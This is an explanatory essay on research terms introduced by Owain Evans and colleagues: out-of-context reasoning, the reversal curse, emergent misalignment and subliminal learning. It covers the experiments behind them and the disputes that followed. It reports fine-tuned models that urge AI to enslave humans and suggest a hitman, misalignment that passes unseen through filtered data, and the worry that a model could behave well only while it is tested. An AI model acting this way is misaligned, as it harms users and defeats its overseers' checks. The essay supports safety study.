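# The terms Owain Evans and his collaborators introduced, and how they spread through AI safety

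## The two terms of 2023: out-of-context reasoning and the reversal curse

Owain Evans is an AI safety researcher who directs Truthful AI, a research group in Berkeley, and lists UC Berkeley as a second affiliation. He and various co-authors introduced or popularized four terms for surprising ways language models generalize from their training: "out-of-context reasoning" and the "reversal curse" in 2023, and "emergent misalignment" and "subliminal learning" in 2025. According to the contribution statements of the two 2023 papers, Evans managed both projects and was the main writer of the first, while his co-authors designed and ran the experiments. Another paper, from 2024, came out of a fellowship in which three researchers worked with him.

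A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which yields a base model. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Both kinds of training change the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the context window changes from one use to the next. The context window is the text available to the model while it answers, which includes the prompt and whatever the model has written so far. Models handle facts in the context window well. The terms of 2023 describe how models handle facts that appeared only in training.

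### Out-of-context reasoning

The term "out-of-context reasoning" appeared in September 2023 in *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023), which proposed a way to forecast "situational awareness" in language models. The paper defined this as a model's knowledge that it is a model and its ability to recognize whether it is being tested or deployed. A model with this awareness could recall a paper about a safety test while taking that test, and behave well until the test was over. The researchers thought the models of the time had little of this awareness, so they looked for a component of it that they could already measure.

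That component was out-of-context reasoning, which they defined as the ability to recall facts learned in training and use them at test time, even though the prompt is not directly related to those facts. More exactly, a model *M* reasons out of context if a training document *d* influences its output *M(x)* on a prompt *x*, and the connection between *d* and *x* takes a sophisticated understanding of both to grasp. The definition excludes cases where the model writes out intermediate steps (chain of thought), because human overseers could read them. They did not rigorously define "sophisticated" and conceded that nearly all reasoning by language models fits the description to some degree.

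Their standard example uses an invented chatbot called Pangolin. Some fine-tuning documents include statements that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin, and others include statements that Pangolin answers in German. The researchers then ask the model how Latent AI's assistant would reply to a question about today's weather, and the correct response is in German. The prompt doesn't contain "Pangolin" or "German", so the model has to combine information from two documents and act on it without having seen any of Pangolin's replies. This is a "two-hop" problem. In the easier "one-hop" version, the prompt names the chatbot.

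The first attempt failed. The team fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter base model, on descriptions of seven such chatbots, each with its own task, repeating every description 300 times. Accuracy on the one-hop version reached at most 6%, up from 2% before fine-tuning, a difference they attributed to noise in the grading. They then replaced the 300 copies with 300 paraphrases ("Want German? Talk to Pangolin"), and accuracy rose to 17%. Adding worked examples from three other chatbots, which were not part of the test, raised it further. With these examples included, larger models did better. For one wording of the prompt, average accuracy rose from 10% in the smallest GPT-3 model to 37% in the largest. On the two-hop version, the best model reached only 9%.

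The results behind these averages varied widely by task. The largest GPT-3 model, which averaged 37%, repeated a fixed sentence on cue every time and gave antonyms in 70% of cases, but it never answered in German. Yet GPT-3 models did answer in German on most of the two-hop questions under one particular wording. The experiment established that the ability existed but was brittle. A separate test shows why it might still matter. Berglund and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model to write positive film reviews, with a hidden bonus about ten times as large for writing in German. Models that had read about Pangolin found the bonus and came to write in German 88% of the time, while control models, which had not read about it, never found the bonus.

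Evans's team took "out-of-context" from a workshop paper published earlier that year, which they credit in a footnote: Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger (2023), *Out-of-Context Meta-Learning in Large Language Models*. That paper used the term more narrowly, for a model's tendency to take in the content of a text more readily if the text resembles material that has proved useful before, such as true statements or authoritative sources. The longer version of October 2023, by Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), *Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks*, describes the set-up in full. The team replaced the names of famous people with random strings and fine-tuned a model on questions and answers about the strings. They also trained it on separate documents that defined which string stood for whom, each starting with one of two nonsense tags, one for true definitions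 and one for false ones. When the model was later given new definitions, it absorbed those with the reliable tag more, although it had not yet been trained on any questions about the new strings. Krasheninnikov and colleagues called this "out-of-context" because the definitions never appeared next to the questions they helped to answer, and because they wanted to distinguish it from in-context learning. Evans's team kept that contrast but replaced "meta-learning" with "reasoning".

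### How the definition shifted

The meaning of "out-of-context reasoning" has since changed. In the March primer *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, Evans (2026) applies the term whenever a model reaches a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning and the reasoning does not appear in the context window. His lead example is the question of who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that immediately answers "Camilo José Cela" has reasoned out of context, while one that first writes down the year, 1989, has reasoned in context.

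The 2023 definition was about where the facts came from, while the new one is about where the reasoning takes place, which lets in many more cases. The Nobel question mentions both Swift and the prize, so it is clear which facts are needed. Evans also lists mental arithmetic such as 28 × (84 − (34 + (99 × 576))), where every number is in the prompt and the model need not recall any document. The finding about reliable sources, from which the phrase came, now counts too. Both definitions exclude reasoning in written-out steps. Evans concedes that it is often impossible to be sure whether a model reasoned or memorized the answer, and he notes that other definitions exist in the literature.

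Later papers use "out-of-context reasoning" in different senses, so a reader has to check which one is meant. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, stay close to the original meaning. In their work, the model sees axioms such as *a* < *b* and *b* < *c* only in training and must then judge whether *a* < *c*. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, abbreviate the term to "OCR" and use it for deducing implications by associating concepts, even concepts without a causal link. They treat it as the single source of both sound generalization and made-up facts, so "reasoning" no longer implies that the model reasons well. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) repeats the 2023 definition and classifies emergent misalignment as an example of it. Evans's primer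 is more cautious and lists the papers that introduced both 2025 terms under miscellaneous related work.

The variant called "inductive" out-of-context reasoning has a reasonably firm meaning. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues introduced it in *Connecting the Dots* (2024) for cases where a model infers a hidden fact from many training documents, none of which contains it. In one task, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 only on distances between "City 50337" and known cities. Afterwards, the model could identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about its food. In another task, they trained it only on pairs of inputs and outputs from an unknown function, and it could then define the function in Python in simple cases such as 3*x* + 2. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks the team compared, and fine-tuning worked better than putting the same examples into the prompt. The results were still unreliable,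 and the team thought it unlikely that models of that time could do this in ways that mattered for safety.

A commenter on the authors' Alignment Forum post found the word "reasoning" "a bit dubious". The commenter argued that the model already has a concept of, say, subtracting 176 and can already describe it in words, and that thousands of small updates only strengthen the link between the label "f" and that concept.

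A year later Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found evidence for something very like this. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. They measured what the addition contributed at 40 token positions, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage, and found that the contributions nearly all lay along a single direction. In effect, fine-tuning had added a constant "steering vector" to the model's internal activity, pushing it towards a concept it already had. In a model trained to prefer safe choices, the words closest to this vector included "cautious" and "reductions", but also the seemingly unrelated "clarinet". Training such a vector directly worked as well as LoRA or better on tests about risk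 preference, cities and functions.

The constant-vector explanation covers only some of what "out-of-context reasoning" refers to. Both methods failed on a fourth task, in which the model should report that it has a hidden trigger, so that task is not evidence for or against the explanation. Wang and colleagues did not test two-hop questions like the Pangolin and Nobel examples, and it is not obvious how a constant vector would explain a model combining two separate facts.

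### The reversal curse

The second term, the reversal curse, refers to the failure of a model trained on "A is B" to generalize automatically to "B is A". For example, a model trained on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" may correctly answer who Tereshkova was. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that this training does not enable the model to say who the first woman in space was. Under the paper's stricter definition, a model given the description assigns the correct name no higher probability than a random name.

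Two of the co-authors, Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland, discovered the effect while working on *Taken out of context*, which already lists it among its limitations as the "Curse of Reversal". Lukas Berglund designed and ran the two best-known experiments. The name came from Evans's group, but others found the same effect at about the same time. Berglund and colleagues credit Roger Grosse and colleagues, who used influence functions to estimate how much a given training example changes a model's output. Grosse's group found that examples in the matching order had far more influence than reversed ones. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who trained models from scratch on synthetic data, published their version a few days after Berglund and colleagues. Krasheninnikov and colleagues saw a related pattern, in that their effect disappeared when the random string came after the name it stood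 for.

The main experiment used invented celebrities so that earlier training could not affect the results. The team wrote short facts, with 30 paraphrases of each, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them in one order only. When the training sentences put the description first ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne"), the model gave the right name for 96.7% of prompts in the same order. When they put the name first, it gave the right description for 50.0%. On prompts that reversed the training order, accuracy fell to 0.1% and 0.0% respectively. Using larger models did not help, and neither did including other facts in both orders, enlarging the dataset from 3,000 to 40,000 examples, or rewriting the facts as questions and answers.

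A second experiment tested GPT-4 on real people. The team asked it to name the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, for example. When given a parent's name and asked for the famous child, it succeeded 33% of the time, and it could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The reverse questions used only parent-child pairs that GPT-4 had already supplied, so the comparison on these pairs is between 100% and 33%. The team says this is weaker evidence than the first experiment, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what data GPT-4 was trained on, and it may have learned to withhold information about private individuals. Llama-1 base models, which were not trained to withhold such information, showed the same asymmetry.

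The reversal curse disappears when "A is B" is in the prompt, because the model can look back at that sentence while it answers the reversed question. When the fact is only in the weights, the answer depends on what training stored. Berglund and colleagues sketch an explanation of why training stores so little. Learning from "A is B" makes the model more likely to predict B after A, so the update may add information about B to the model's internal representation of A. Nothing in that step rewards a change to the representation of B, since the model did not have to predict A from B. The authors inferred that models can deduce "B is A" from "A is B", but that training on "A is B" does not teach them "B is A".

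### Remedies, and whether "curse" is the right word

The name prompted researchers to look for fixes. If a model learns only the direction it reads, they can train it on both. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, a paper from Meta, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) used every training text twice, once as written and once with the word order reversed but the names of people and places intact. They did not expect larger datasets to solve the problem, because most facts are rare and a rare fact may appear in only one order. On an artificial task with invented codes, accuracy on reversed facts rose from 0% to 100%. On questions about real celebrities, which proved much harder, a model with 1.4 billion parameters improved from 0.9% to 3.6% at naming the child when given the parent, and reached 10.4% with ten tries per question.

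Other researchers attributed the reversal curse to the training objective, which is to predict each token from those before it. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, attribute this view to Lv and colleagues (2024) and Kitouni and colleagues (2024), the second of whom generalized the name to "factorization curse". Models trained with a different objective do perform differently. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) presents LLaDA, which learns to restore missing tokens using the text on both sides. Given a line from a famous Chinese poem, LLaDA supplied the following line 48.8% of the time and the preceding line 42.4% of the time. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 82.7% and 34.3%. LLaDA's gap is small partly because its score on following lines is so low, but it did better than GPT-4o on preceding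 lines.

Which part of the objective matters has become clearer. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, repeated the invented-celebrity test on Gemma-3 4B. Standard training still gave close to 0% on reversed questions, even though the model saw half of the facts in both orders. When the researchers placed a copy with words blanked out before each sentence, so that the model had to fill in the blanks from what followed, accuracy rose to 45.0%. It fell back to 0% once they stopped blanking out the name that the reversed question asks for. A model evidently has to practise producing a name from its description before it can do so. Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked for signs that the repaired model held one fact usable in both directions, and found little. The internal states for a fact and its reverse lay far apart, and a simple linear classifier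 could not tell such a pair from two unrelated facts. The model seems to have stored the fact twice. (A more complicated link between the two entries remains possible.)

Researchers disagree about how fundamental the reversal curse is. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) treats it as an inherent flaw that known remedies do not fundamentally fix, and Evans's primer still calls it a "fundamental limitation" of models that predict the next token. Ma and colleagues reject this view. They kept the ordinary training objective and added no reversed facts, but included sentences in the training data that carry no information, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". A model with one billion parameters then answered about 50% of reversed questions correctly, up from zero.

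They also give a proof for a one-layer transformer. Each pair consists of *a* and *b*, and the margin is the score of the correct answer minus the score of a wrong one. After training on *a* → *b* alone, the margin on the reversed question is exactly 0 against every other candidate *a*, so the model can only guess among the candidates. Adding the statements *a* → *a* and *b* → *b* makes the margin positive, because gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends towards the simplest weight matrix that fits the data, and the simplest matrix that fits both kinds of statement also links *b* back to *a*. The proof assumes that the model represents "wife of" as the exact opposite of "husband of". Ma and colleagues also show that the reversal task with these additions is equivalent to an out-of-context reasoning task as Huang and colleagues define it, which connects the two terms of 2023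 mathematically.

The method is less reliable in practice than in the proof. Accuracy was nearly 100% when each "name" was a one-token number, but 10% when names were three tokens long. The plainer sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work at all in the real model. Still, the experiment refutes the claim that a next-token model must train on a reversed fact to answer the reversed question.

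The wording has also drawn objections. "A is B" suggests an identity, which would imply "B is A", but many true sentences of that form, such as "every violin is an instrument", do not reverse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) makes this point and recommends speaking of a relation and its proper inverse, such as "parent of" and "child of". The word "curse" can also suggest that models do not understand inverse relations. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) tested this in a controlled setting and traced the failure to the left-to-right order of training. The failure largely disappeared when models were trained on facts in both orders. Accuracy on reversed facts is not always zero either. Shaki and colleagues trained only the representations of new symbols, keeping the rest of the model fixed, and found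 that models mostly did better than chance on symmetry, though not consistently.

It is less clear whether the best current models still fail in ordinary use. The controlled experiments of 2026 with Gemma-3 4B and the one-billion-parameter Llama confirm the effect under standard fine-tuning, but these are small models, and GPT-4o is several generations old. A large model's training data will also contain most well-known facts in both orders, which hides the problem. *RECALL* (2025) reports that some naturally occurring patterns in training text weaken the effect. *The Reversal Curse* (2023) had already suggested that varied training data might mask the curse, and that it would remain visible mainly in rarely mentioned facts, like the name of a film star's mother.

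## Emergent misalignment: what the term covers and the dispute over its name

Emergent misalignment is broad misalignment that follows from fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour. A misaligned model behaves in harmful or unwanted ways its developer did not intend, even when the user asks for nothing harmful. Evans and his co-authors introduced the term in a February 2025 preprint. Within months, other groups were using it, and a referee for *Nature* had asked the authors to drop it.

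### The insecure-code experiment

The discovery was an accident. *Emergent Misalignment*, the slides for a conference talk by Betley, Tan and colleagues, traces it to an earlier project on whether models can describe behaviours they picked up in training. The team had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, and when they asked whether it was aligned with human values, it replied "No". *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the *Nature* article by Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), credits the initial finding to Jan Betley and Anna Sztyber-Betley. Evans supervised the project. In *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, a podcast interview by Qureshi (2026) for 80,000 Hours, Evans recalls that the group ran a small survey asking people to predict the result without revealing it, and that respondents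 did not expect it.

The training data consisted of 6,000 coding requests, each answered only with code that contained a security vulnerability. The code had no comments or warnings, and the team removed anything that mentioned security. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also gives everyone on the computer full access to the copy. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o wrote insecure code in response to more than 80% of new requests. Its behavior also changed outside coding. It asserted that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested a hitman to a user who had had enough of their husband. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The figure for the newer GPT-4.1, once fine-tuned, was about 50%.

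Three comparison models narrow down the cause. The team fine-tuned one of them on the same coding requests, but with secure code as the answers. It stayed aligned, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to produce the effect.

Another comparison was with a jailbroken model, one that no longer refuses harmful requests. The team fine-tuned it on a dataset in which 2% of the answers complied with such requests and the rest were harmless. It complied with harmful requests but rarely gave harmful answers to innocent ones, whereas the insecure-code model refused most harmful requests and gave malicious answers to innocent ones. A general loss of refusals therefore does not explain the insecure-code model's behaviour.

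The remaining control used the same insecure code, but the user asked for it, for instance to teach a class on computer security. The misalignment disappeared, so the code alone was not enough to cause it. Betley and colleagues concluded that the misalignment depends on the intention the answers seem to reveal, since giving a novice unsafe code without warning is malicious in a way that supplying it on request is not.

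Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, have since revisited this last control and found that, in GPT-4.1, a legitimate purpose weakens the effect but does not remove it. They wrapped the test questions in a note resembling the training requests, which mentioned a class and ended "This is for legitimate purposes only". GPT-4.1 models trained on requested insecure code then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. The rate was only 0.3% for GPT-4o, the model in the original experiment.

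### Jailbreaking and goal misgeneralization

*Nature* published the referees' reports and the authors' replies as a *Peer Review File*, much of which debates whether the effect was new. Referee 2 thought it was largely familiar. Arditi and colleagues had shown in 2024 that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests, so it seemed unsurprising that training on narrow data could switch off refusals everywhere. The authors replied that refusals protect against misuse, where a person wants harm and the model helps, whereas their models produced harm that nobody had requested. The jailbreak control supports them, because their models still refused most harmful requests, which they would not have done if they had simply unlearned refusing.

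Goal misgeneralization was harder to separate from emergent misalignment. It occurs when a model learns a goal that works in training but differs from what its developers wanted, then pursues that goal in new situations. Referee 1, who recommended publication, observed that goals by their nature carry over to new situations, so "almost any misaligned goals could qualify" as emergent misalignment. The referee also asked whether most fine-tuning attacks would qualify.

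The authors distinguished emergent misalignment from the attacks by how the new behaviour relates to the training data. A model trained to comply with some harmful requests goes on to comply with similar ones, whereas in emergent misalignment the new behaviour has only misalignment in common with the training data. They also answered that their models do not appear to have goals, since the misaligned answers showed no common aim and the models behaved much the same whether a prompt told them they would gain or lose points.

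This satisfied Referee 1, but Referee 2 still held that the model "just infers a latent objective" in training and applies it elsewhere. The authors strongly disagreed, citing work by OpenAI and others that had found internal features for a "toxic persona". A persona is a character with recognisable traits that a model can speak as, and they considered this very different from an objective.

In their first reply to the referees, Evans and his collaborators called the exact relationship between emergent misalignment and goal misgeneralization "very unclear". They were more confident in the published article, which presents emergent misalignment as "a qualitatively different failure mode". The evidence suggests that these models do not plan towards anything. It is weaker against the idea that they want harm for its own sake, and Referee 1 had noticed answers that declared pleasure in human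 suffering. The extent to which the character expressed in such answers has a goal depends partly on how one defines a goal.

### What "emergent" means

Referee 2 also objected to the name. In the first round, the referee called "emergent misalignment" overclaiming and "hype", and said it probably misused a term from the study of complex systems, where emergence usually means collective behaviour arising from many interacting parts. The referee proposed "narrow-to-wide misalignment" or something similar, and added that calling the effect emergent would require showing that it extended beyond code.

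The authors declined to change the term. They wrote that changing it would be impractical because several later publications already used it, and that AI researchers use "emergent" differently.

In the second round, Referee 2 rejected the argument from usage and told the authors not to make *Nature* "complicit in this confusion". The referee wrote that the effect was not emergent, even in the sense used in language model research, and that "misalignment" was poorly defined. The referee added that if the authors changed the name, they could publicly explain why and invite others to follow.

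This time the authors apologized for having given too few arguments, and they appealed to the definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022), which calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. The authors argued that this sense was well established in machine learning and that their usage fitted it. They also pointed out that *Nature Human Behaviour* had published a paper that used "emergent" in its title in a similar sense.

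The appeal to Wei and colleagues is hard to reconcile with what the authors had reportedly written earlier. In *"Emergent misalignment" vs "Jailbroken models"*, the blogger yongzx quotes a passage of the February 2025 preprint that distinguishes it from another group's work because "they use 'emergent' to mean arising from scale". If the quotation is representative, the authors first set aside the meaning they later relied on.

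It also conflicts with evidence the authors cited in their first reply. Referee 2 had complained that the effect was weak outside GPT-4o, and they answered with Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. That team fine-tuned chat models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, and reached misalignment rates of up to 40%. The models ranged from 32 billion parameters down to 0.5 billion, which is tiny by current standards, and even the smallest showed the effect. This is good evidence that the effect is general and not limited to large models. Turner and colleagues did find that misaligned answers became more frequent with size in the Qwen and Llama families, though not in Gemma, but that doesn't show the effect is absent below a certain size.

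The defence works better for the insecure-code dataset alone. Betley and colleagues found the effect nearly absent in weaker models trained on that dataset, and it was stronger in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o. Evans suggested in the 80,000 Hours interview that weaker models may not fully see why the training behaviour is bad, because a model has to spot the vulnerability, notice that the user did not ask for it, and understand that the user may be fooled. If so, how capable a model must be to show the effect depends on the dataset, and harmful medical advice affects small models because its badness is easier to see.

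The article came out in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. The title omits the disputed term, but the text still uses it and ties "emergent" to behaviours found only in models "of sufficient size or abilities". The published exchange does not explain the choice of title. The 2025 conference version already contrasted narrow and broad in its subtitle, *Narrow finetuning can produce broadly misaligned LLMs*. In most papers, "emergent" now means little more than that nobody trained for or expected the broad behaviour. "Narrow-to-wide" would have conveyed this too, without suggesting that the behaviour appears only above a certain model size.

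### How much misalignment the tests find

The figures of 20% and 50% come from eight questions that the team selected. Another 48 questions, fixed in advance, gave lower rates, which Referee 2 noted were around 3% or less for every model but GPT-4o. The team replied that GPT-4.1 had a much higher rate on the same 48 questions, and that two larger benchmarks, one on truthfulness and one on ethical choices in games, also showed a clear difference. They also said the paper aimed to show that the effect exists. Its size varies with the model and the prompt, and they considered a model that tells users to kill themselves a serious problem even if it does so only a few percent of the time.

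That is a fair answer for a claim that the effect exists, but later studies have used the same questions to compare datasets and remedies, where the size of the effect matters. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, criticize the field for testing on about 50 questions and sometimes fewer than ten. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, added 1,414 everyday questions of the kind people ask chatbots. They found that misalignment was broad but uneven, and they could use the model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would get misaligned answers. The rate measured on a small set of questions can therefore depend heavily on which questions are in it. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that longer prompts also shift the measured rate substantially.

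The scoring is another weak point. GPT-4o graded each answer from 0 to 100 for harm, and a similar judge filtered out incoherent answers. Referee 2 wanted a comparison with human graders. The researchers had checked that the judge could tell a model told to be evil from one told to be helpful. They had also read answers themselves and broadly agreed with its scores, though they found some failures. Gupta and colleagues later scored the same set of answers, taken from other fine-tuning experiments, in several ways. The share classed as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and whether borderline scores counted. Differences of a few percentage points between studies may therefore come from the grading.

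Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on the insecure code to find out whether emergent misalignment depends on safety training. The model answered everything with code, so they embedded the test questions in a programming task. It gave many misaligned answers, which suggests that safety training is not required. But some answers were hard to classify under any grading scheme. One was a line of code that makes a web page display "join my cult", which is both insecure code, as in training, and a misaligned statement. The team tightened its filter, checked by hand that the remaining answers usually contained more than insecure code, and advised caution about the absolute numbers.

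According to the slides, about 58% of the fine-tuned base model's answers were misaligned when the prompt labelled the model "Assistant", but under 6% when the label was "User_2". Fine-tuning seems to have altered the assistant character more than the model's writing in general.

### Bad taste and conditional misalignment

The criterion from the peer review requires bad behaviour in training and different bad behaviour afterwards. Some datasets barely meet the first requirement. Gupta and colleagues repeated two experiments by other researchers, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences in one and on crude but harmless toilet-related material in the other. The models gave misaligned answers 5.88% and 4.52% of the time, respectively. Gupta and colleagues treat these rates as a baseline that studies of emergent misalignment should subtract, because unusual data may erode a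 model's safety training without teaching it malice.

Evans had responded similarly to the original toilet-humour experiment. He wrote that fine-tuning on benign data can by itself produce 1–2% misalignment on these tests, and suggested a comparison with a model trained on similar prompts with ordinary answers. This objection doesn't undermine the insecure-code result, because misalignment in the secure-code control stayed near zero. A rate of a few percent is much harder to interpret without such a control.

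Evans told 80,000 Hours that he was unsure "whether one should really call it emergent misalignment" when a model is trained on examples of bad taste. He said the term might fit because a persona that wants to be unhelpful would write unsafe code and give dangerous medical advice. When someone asks for a film, the worst that persona can do is recommend a terrible one. The model may therefore infer the same persona from bad recommendations, though they are much weaker evidence.

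Dubiński and colleagues, including Evans, use the term "conditional misalignment" for models that pass the standard tests but become misaligned when a prompt resembles their training data. The bad behaviour is obvious in those contexts, and the group still counts it as emergent misalignment because it goes beyond anything in that data.

Evans (2025) offered a possible explanation in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk given that April. The assistant could fit the insecure-code data by being malicious only when it writes code. It becomes malicious in general because every training example encourages malice and none rewards good behaviour elsewhere. Adding harmless examples gives the model an incentive to behave well outside code.

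Dubiński and colleagues observed this separation in GPT-4o after training it on recipes. The fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient, and the others were normal. With 20% poisonous recipes, the model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a prompt described a user bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

The same pattern undercuts dilution as a proposed remedy. Researchers at OpenAI had found that insecure code had to make up at least 75% of a training mix to cause emergent misalignment, which suggested that diluting it was a good protection. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, and fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix. But when they told the model to format its answers as Python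 strings, 22.3% were misaligned with only 20% insecure code in the mix.

Training on good data afterwards worked better. After 10,000 helpful examples, the rate with the coding cue fell to 0.41%, compared with zero for the original model.

Inoculation prompting had mixed results. In this technique, developers add an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look expected, so that learning it doesn't require a change in the model's character. In one test, the team trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The resulting models nearly always claimed to be Hitler when prompted with that instruction and almost never did when prompted without it, though some also did when told never to adopt unexpected characters. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona unless the later instruction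 was very close to the one used in training.

*ContextLift* (2026) reports a similar weakness in models trained on bad security, legal and medical advice. Mixing in general safety examples cut the rate of misaligned answers from 34–38% to 1.9–5.6%, but a single sentence alluding to the field raised it again, to 58.2% in the medical case. Replacing half of the safety examples with modified copies lowered the medical rate to 12.8%. The model still gave bad advice on direct medical questions almost every time.

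## Subliminal learning: what the term covers and where its use has widened

Subliminal learning is the passing of a trait from one model to another through training data that has no meaningful connection to the trait. The teacher is the model that generates the data, and the student is the model trained on it. The term comes from *Subliminal Learning* (2025), whose equal first authors, Alex Cloud and Minh Le, were both in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Evans is the last of the eight authors, who also include Samuel Marks of Anthropic and two of Evans's co-authors on emergent misalignment.

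### From owls to misalignment

The team gave a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that gave it a preference for owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that broke a strict numbers-only format. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining answers, without the owl prompt, and asked it to name its favourite animal.

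According to a Nature Asia press release, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students whose teacher had a favourite animal or tree named that favourite over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. The 12% figure is a better baseline than the model's rate before training because it accounts for any effect that training on numbers has by itself.

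A fondness for owls is harmless, so the team also tried misaligned teachers. Students trained on such a teacher's numbers gave harmful answers, even after the team had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In a more realistic version, a teacher with emergent misalignment from training on insecure code wrote out its reasoning on maths problems. The team kept only solutions with correct answers and reasoning that looked aligned. Students trained on these solutions still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. This matters in practice because AI companies often train one model on another's outputs, which is called distillation, after filtering those outputs for safety.

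*Nature* published the work on 15 April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. The title doesn't include the term "subliminal learning", just as the published title of the emergent misalignment paper doesn't include "emergent misalignment".

### Evidence that the signal is not in the meaning

To check whether the filters had missed something, Cloud and Le's team searched the data for the trait. Language models prompted to look for it could not detect it reliably, and the researchers found no sign of it in the many examples they read. Putting the examples in a model's prompt, instead of training on them, did not reliably reveal the trait either. The reversal curse shows the opposite pattern, since models can reverse a fact given in the prompt but often fail to reverse one learned in training.

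These tests could have missed a meaning too faint for any of the detectors. The comparison between base models is stronger evidence against such a meaning. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a student based on Qwen2.5, a Chinese open model. Evans told 80,000 Hours that if certain numbers were associated with owls, both models should have learned the association, since developers train them on very similar text. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, but Cloud and colleagues think OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint, which would explain the exception.

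Later sources state the shared-base condition less strictly. The 2025 summary says the effect "only occurs" when teacher and student share a base model, whereas Nature Asia writes "mainly". *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports weak transfer between different base models and says Simon Schrodi's group found it too.

### The theorem and the digit experiment

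Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the student starts from the same weights as the teacher did, one sufficiently small step of gradient descent on the teacher's outputs, whatever they are about, moves the student towards the teacher.

In a simplified case, the teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher's weights are then shifted by a small amount *Δ*. On a given input, their outputs differ by roughly *JΔ*, where the matrix *J* describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction *JᵀJΔ*. The dot product of this movement with *Δ* is |*JΔ*|², which cannot be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or, at worst, neither towards it nor away. If the two models had started from different weights, they would not share the same *J*, and the argument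 would fail.

The theorem helps explain the effect but does not fully account for the owl result. It covers one small training step, while fine-tuning takes many, and it does not show that any particular trait will change enough to notice. It also applies to a teacher whose weights have changed, whereas the owl teacher was only given a different prompt.

The digit experiment shows the same principle in a small network. The teacher had learned to classify handwritten digits. The student started from the same initial weights and learned to match only the teacher's outputs that don't represent digit classes, without seeing any handwritten digits. It could still classify digits afterwards. Associations between words or numbers can't explain this result, although a small image classifier is very different from a language model.

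### A hard case: Gemini and the year 2026

Calling learning "subliminal" therefore means that the data never had a meaningful connection to the trait, which is a stronger claim than saying that a filter failed. A case from Google DeepMind shows the difference.

Some Gemini models express doubt that the year is 2026. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, an informal post by its interpretability team, traces how a model acquires this habit during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example answers. The researchers took 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model without the habit, and varied the source of the answers. The base version of Gemini 3 Flash expressed doubt about the date after they trained it on answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not after they trained it on Olmo's original answers.

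They then looked at the 734 prompts where either model's answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's removed the habit, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. After the deletion, the student had no examples of how to treat dates and apparently learned this from the rest of Gemini's answers.

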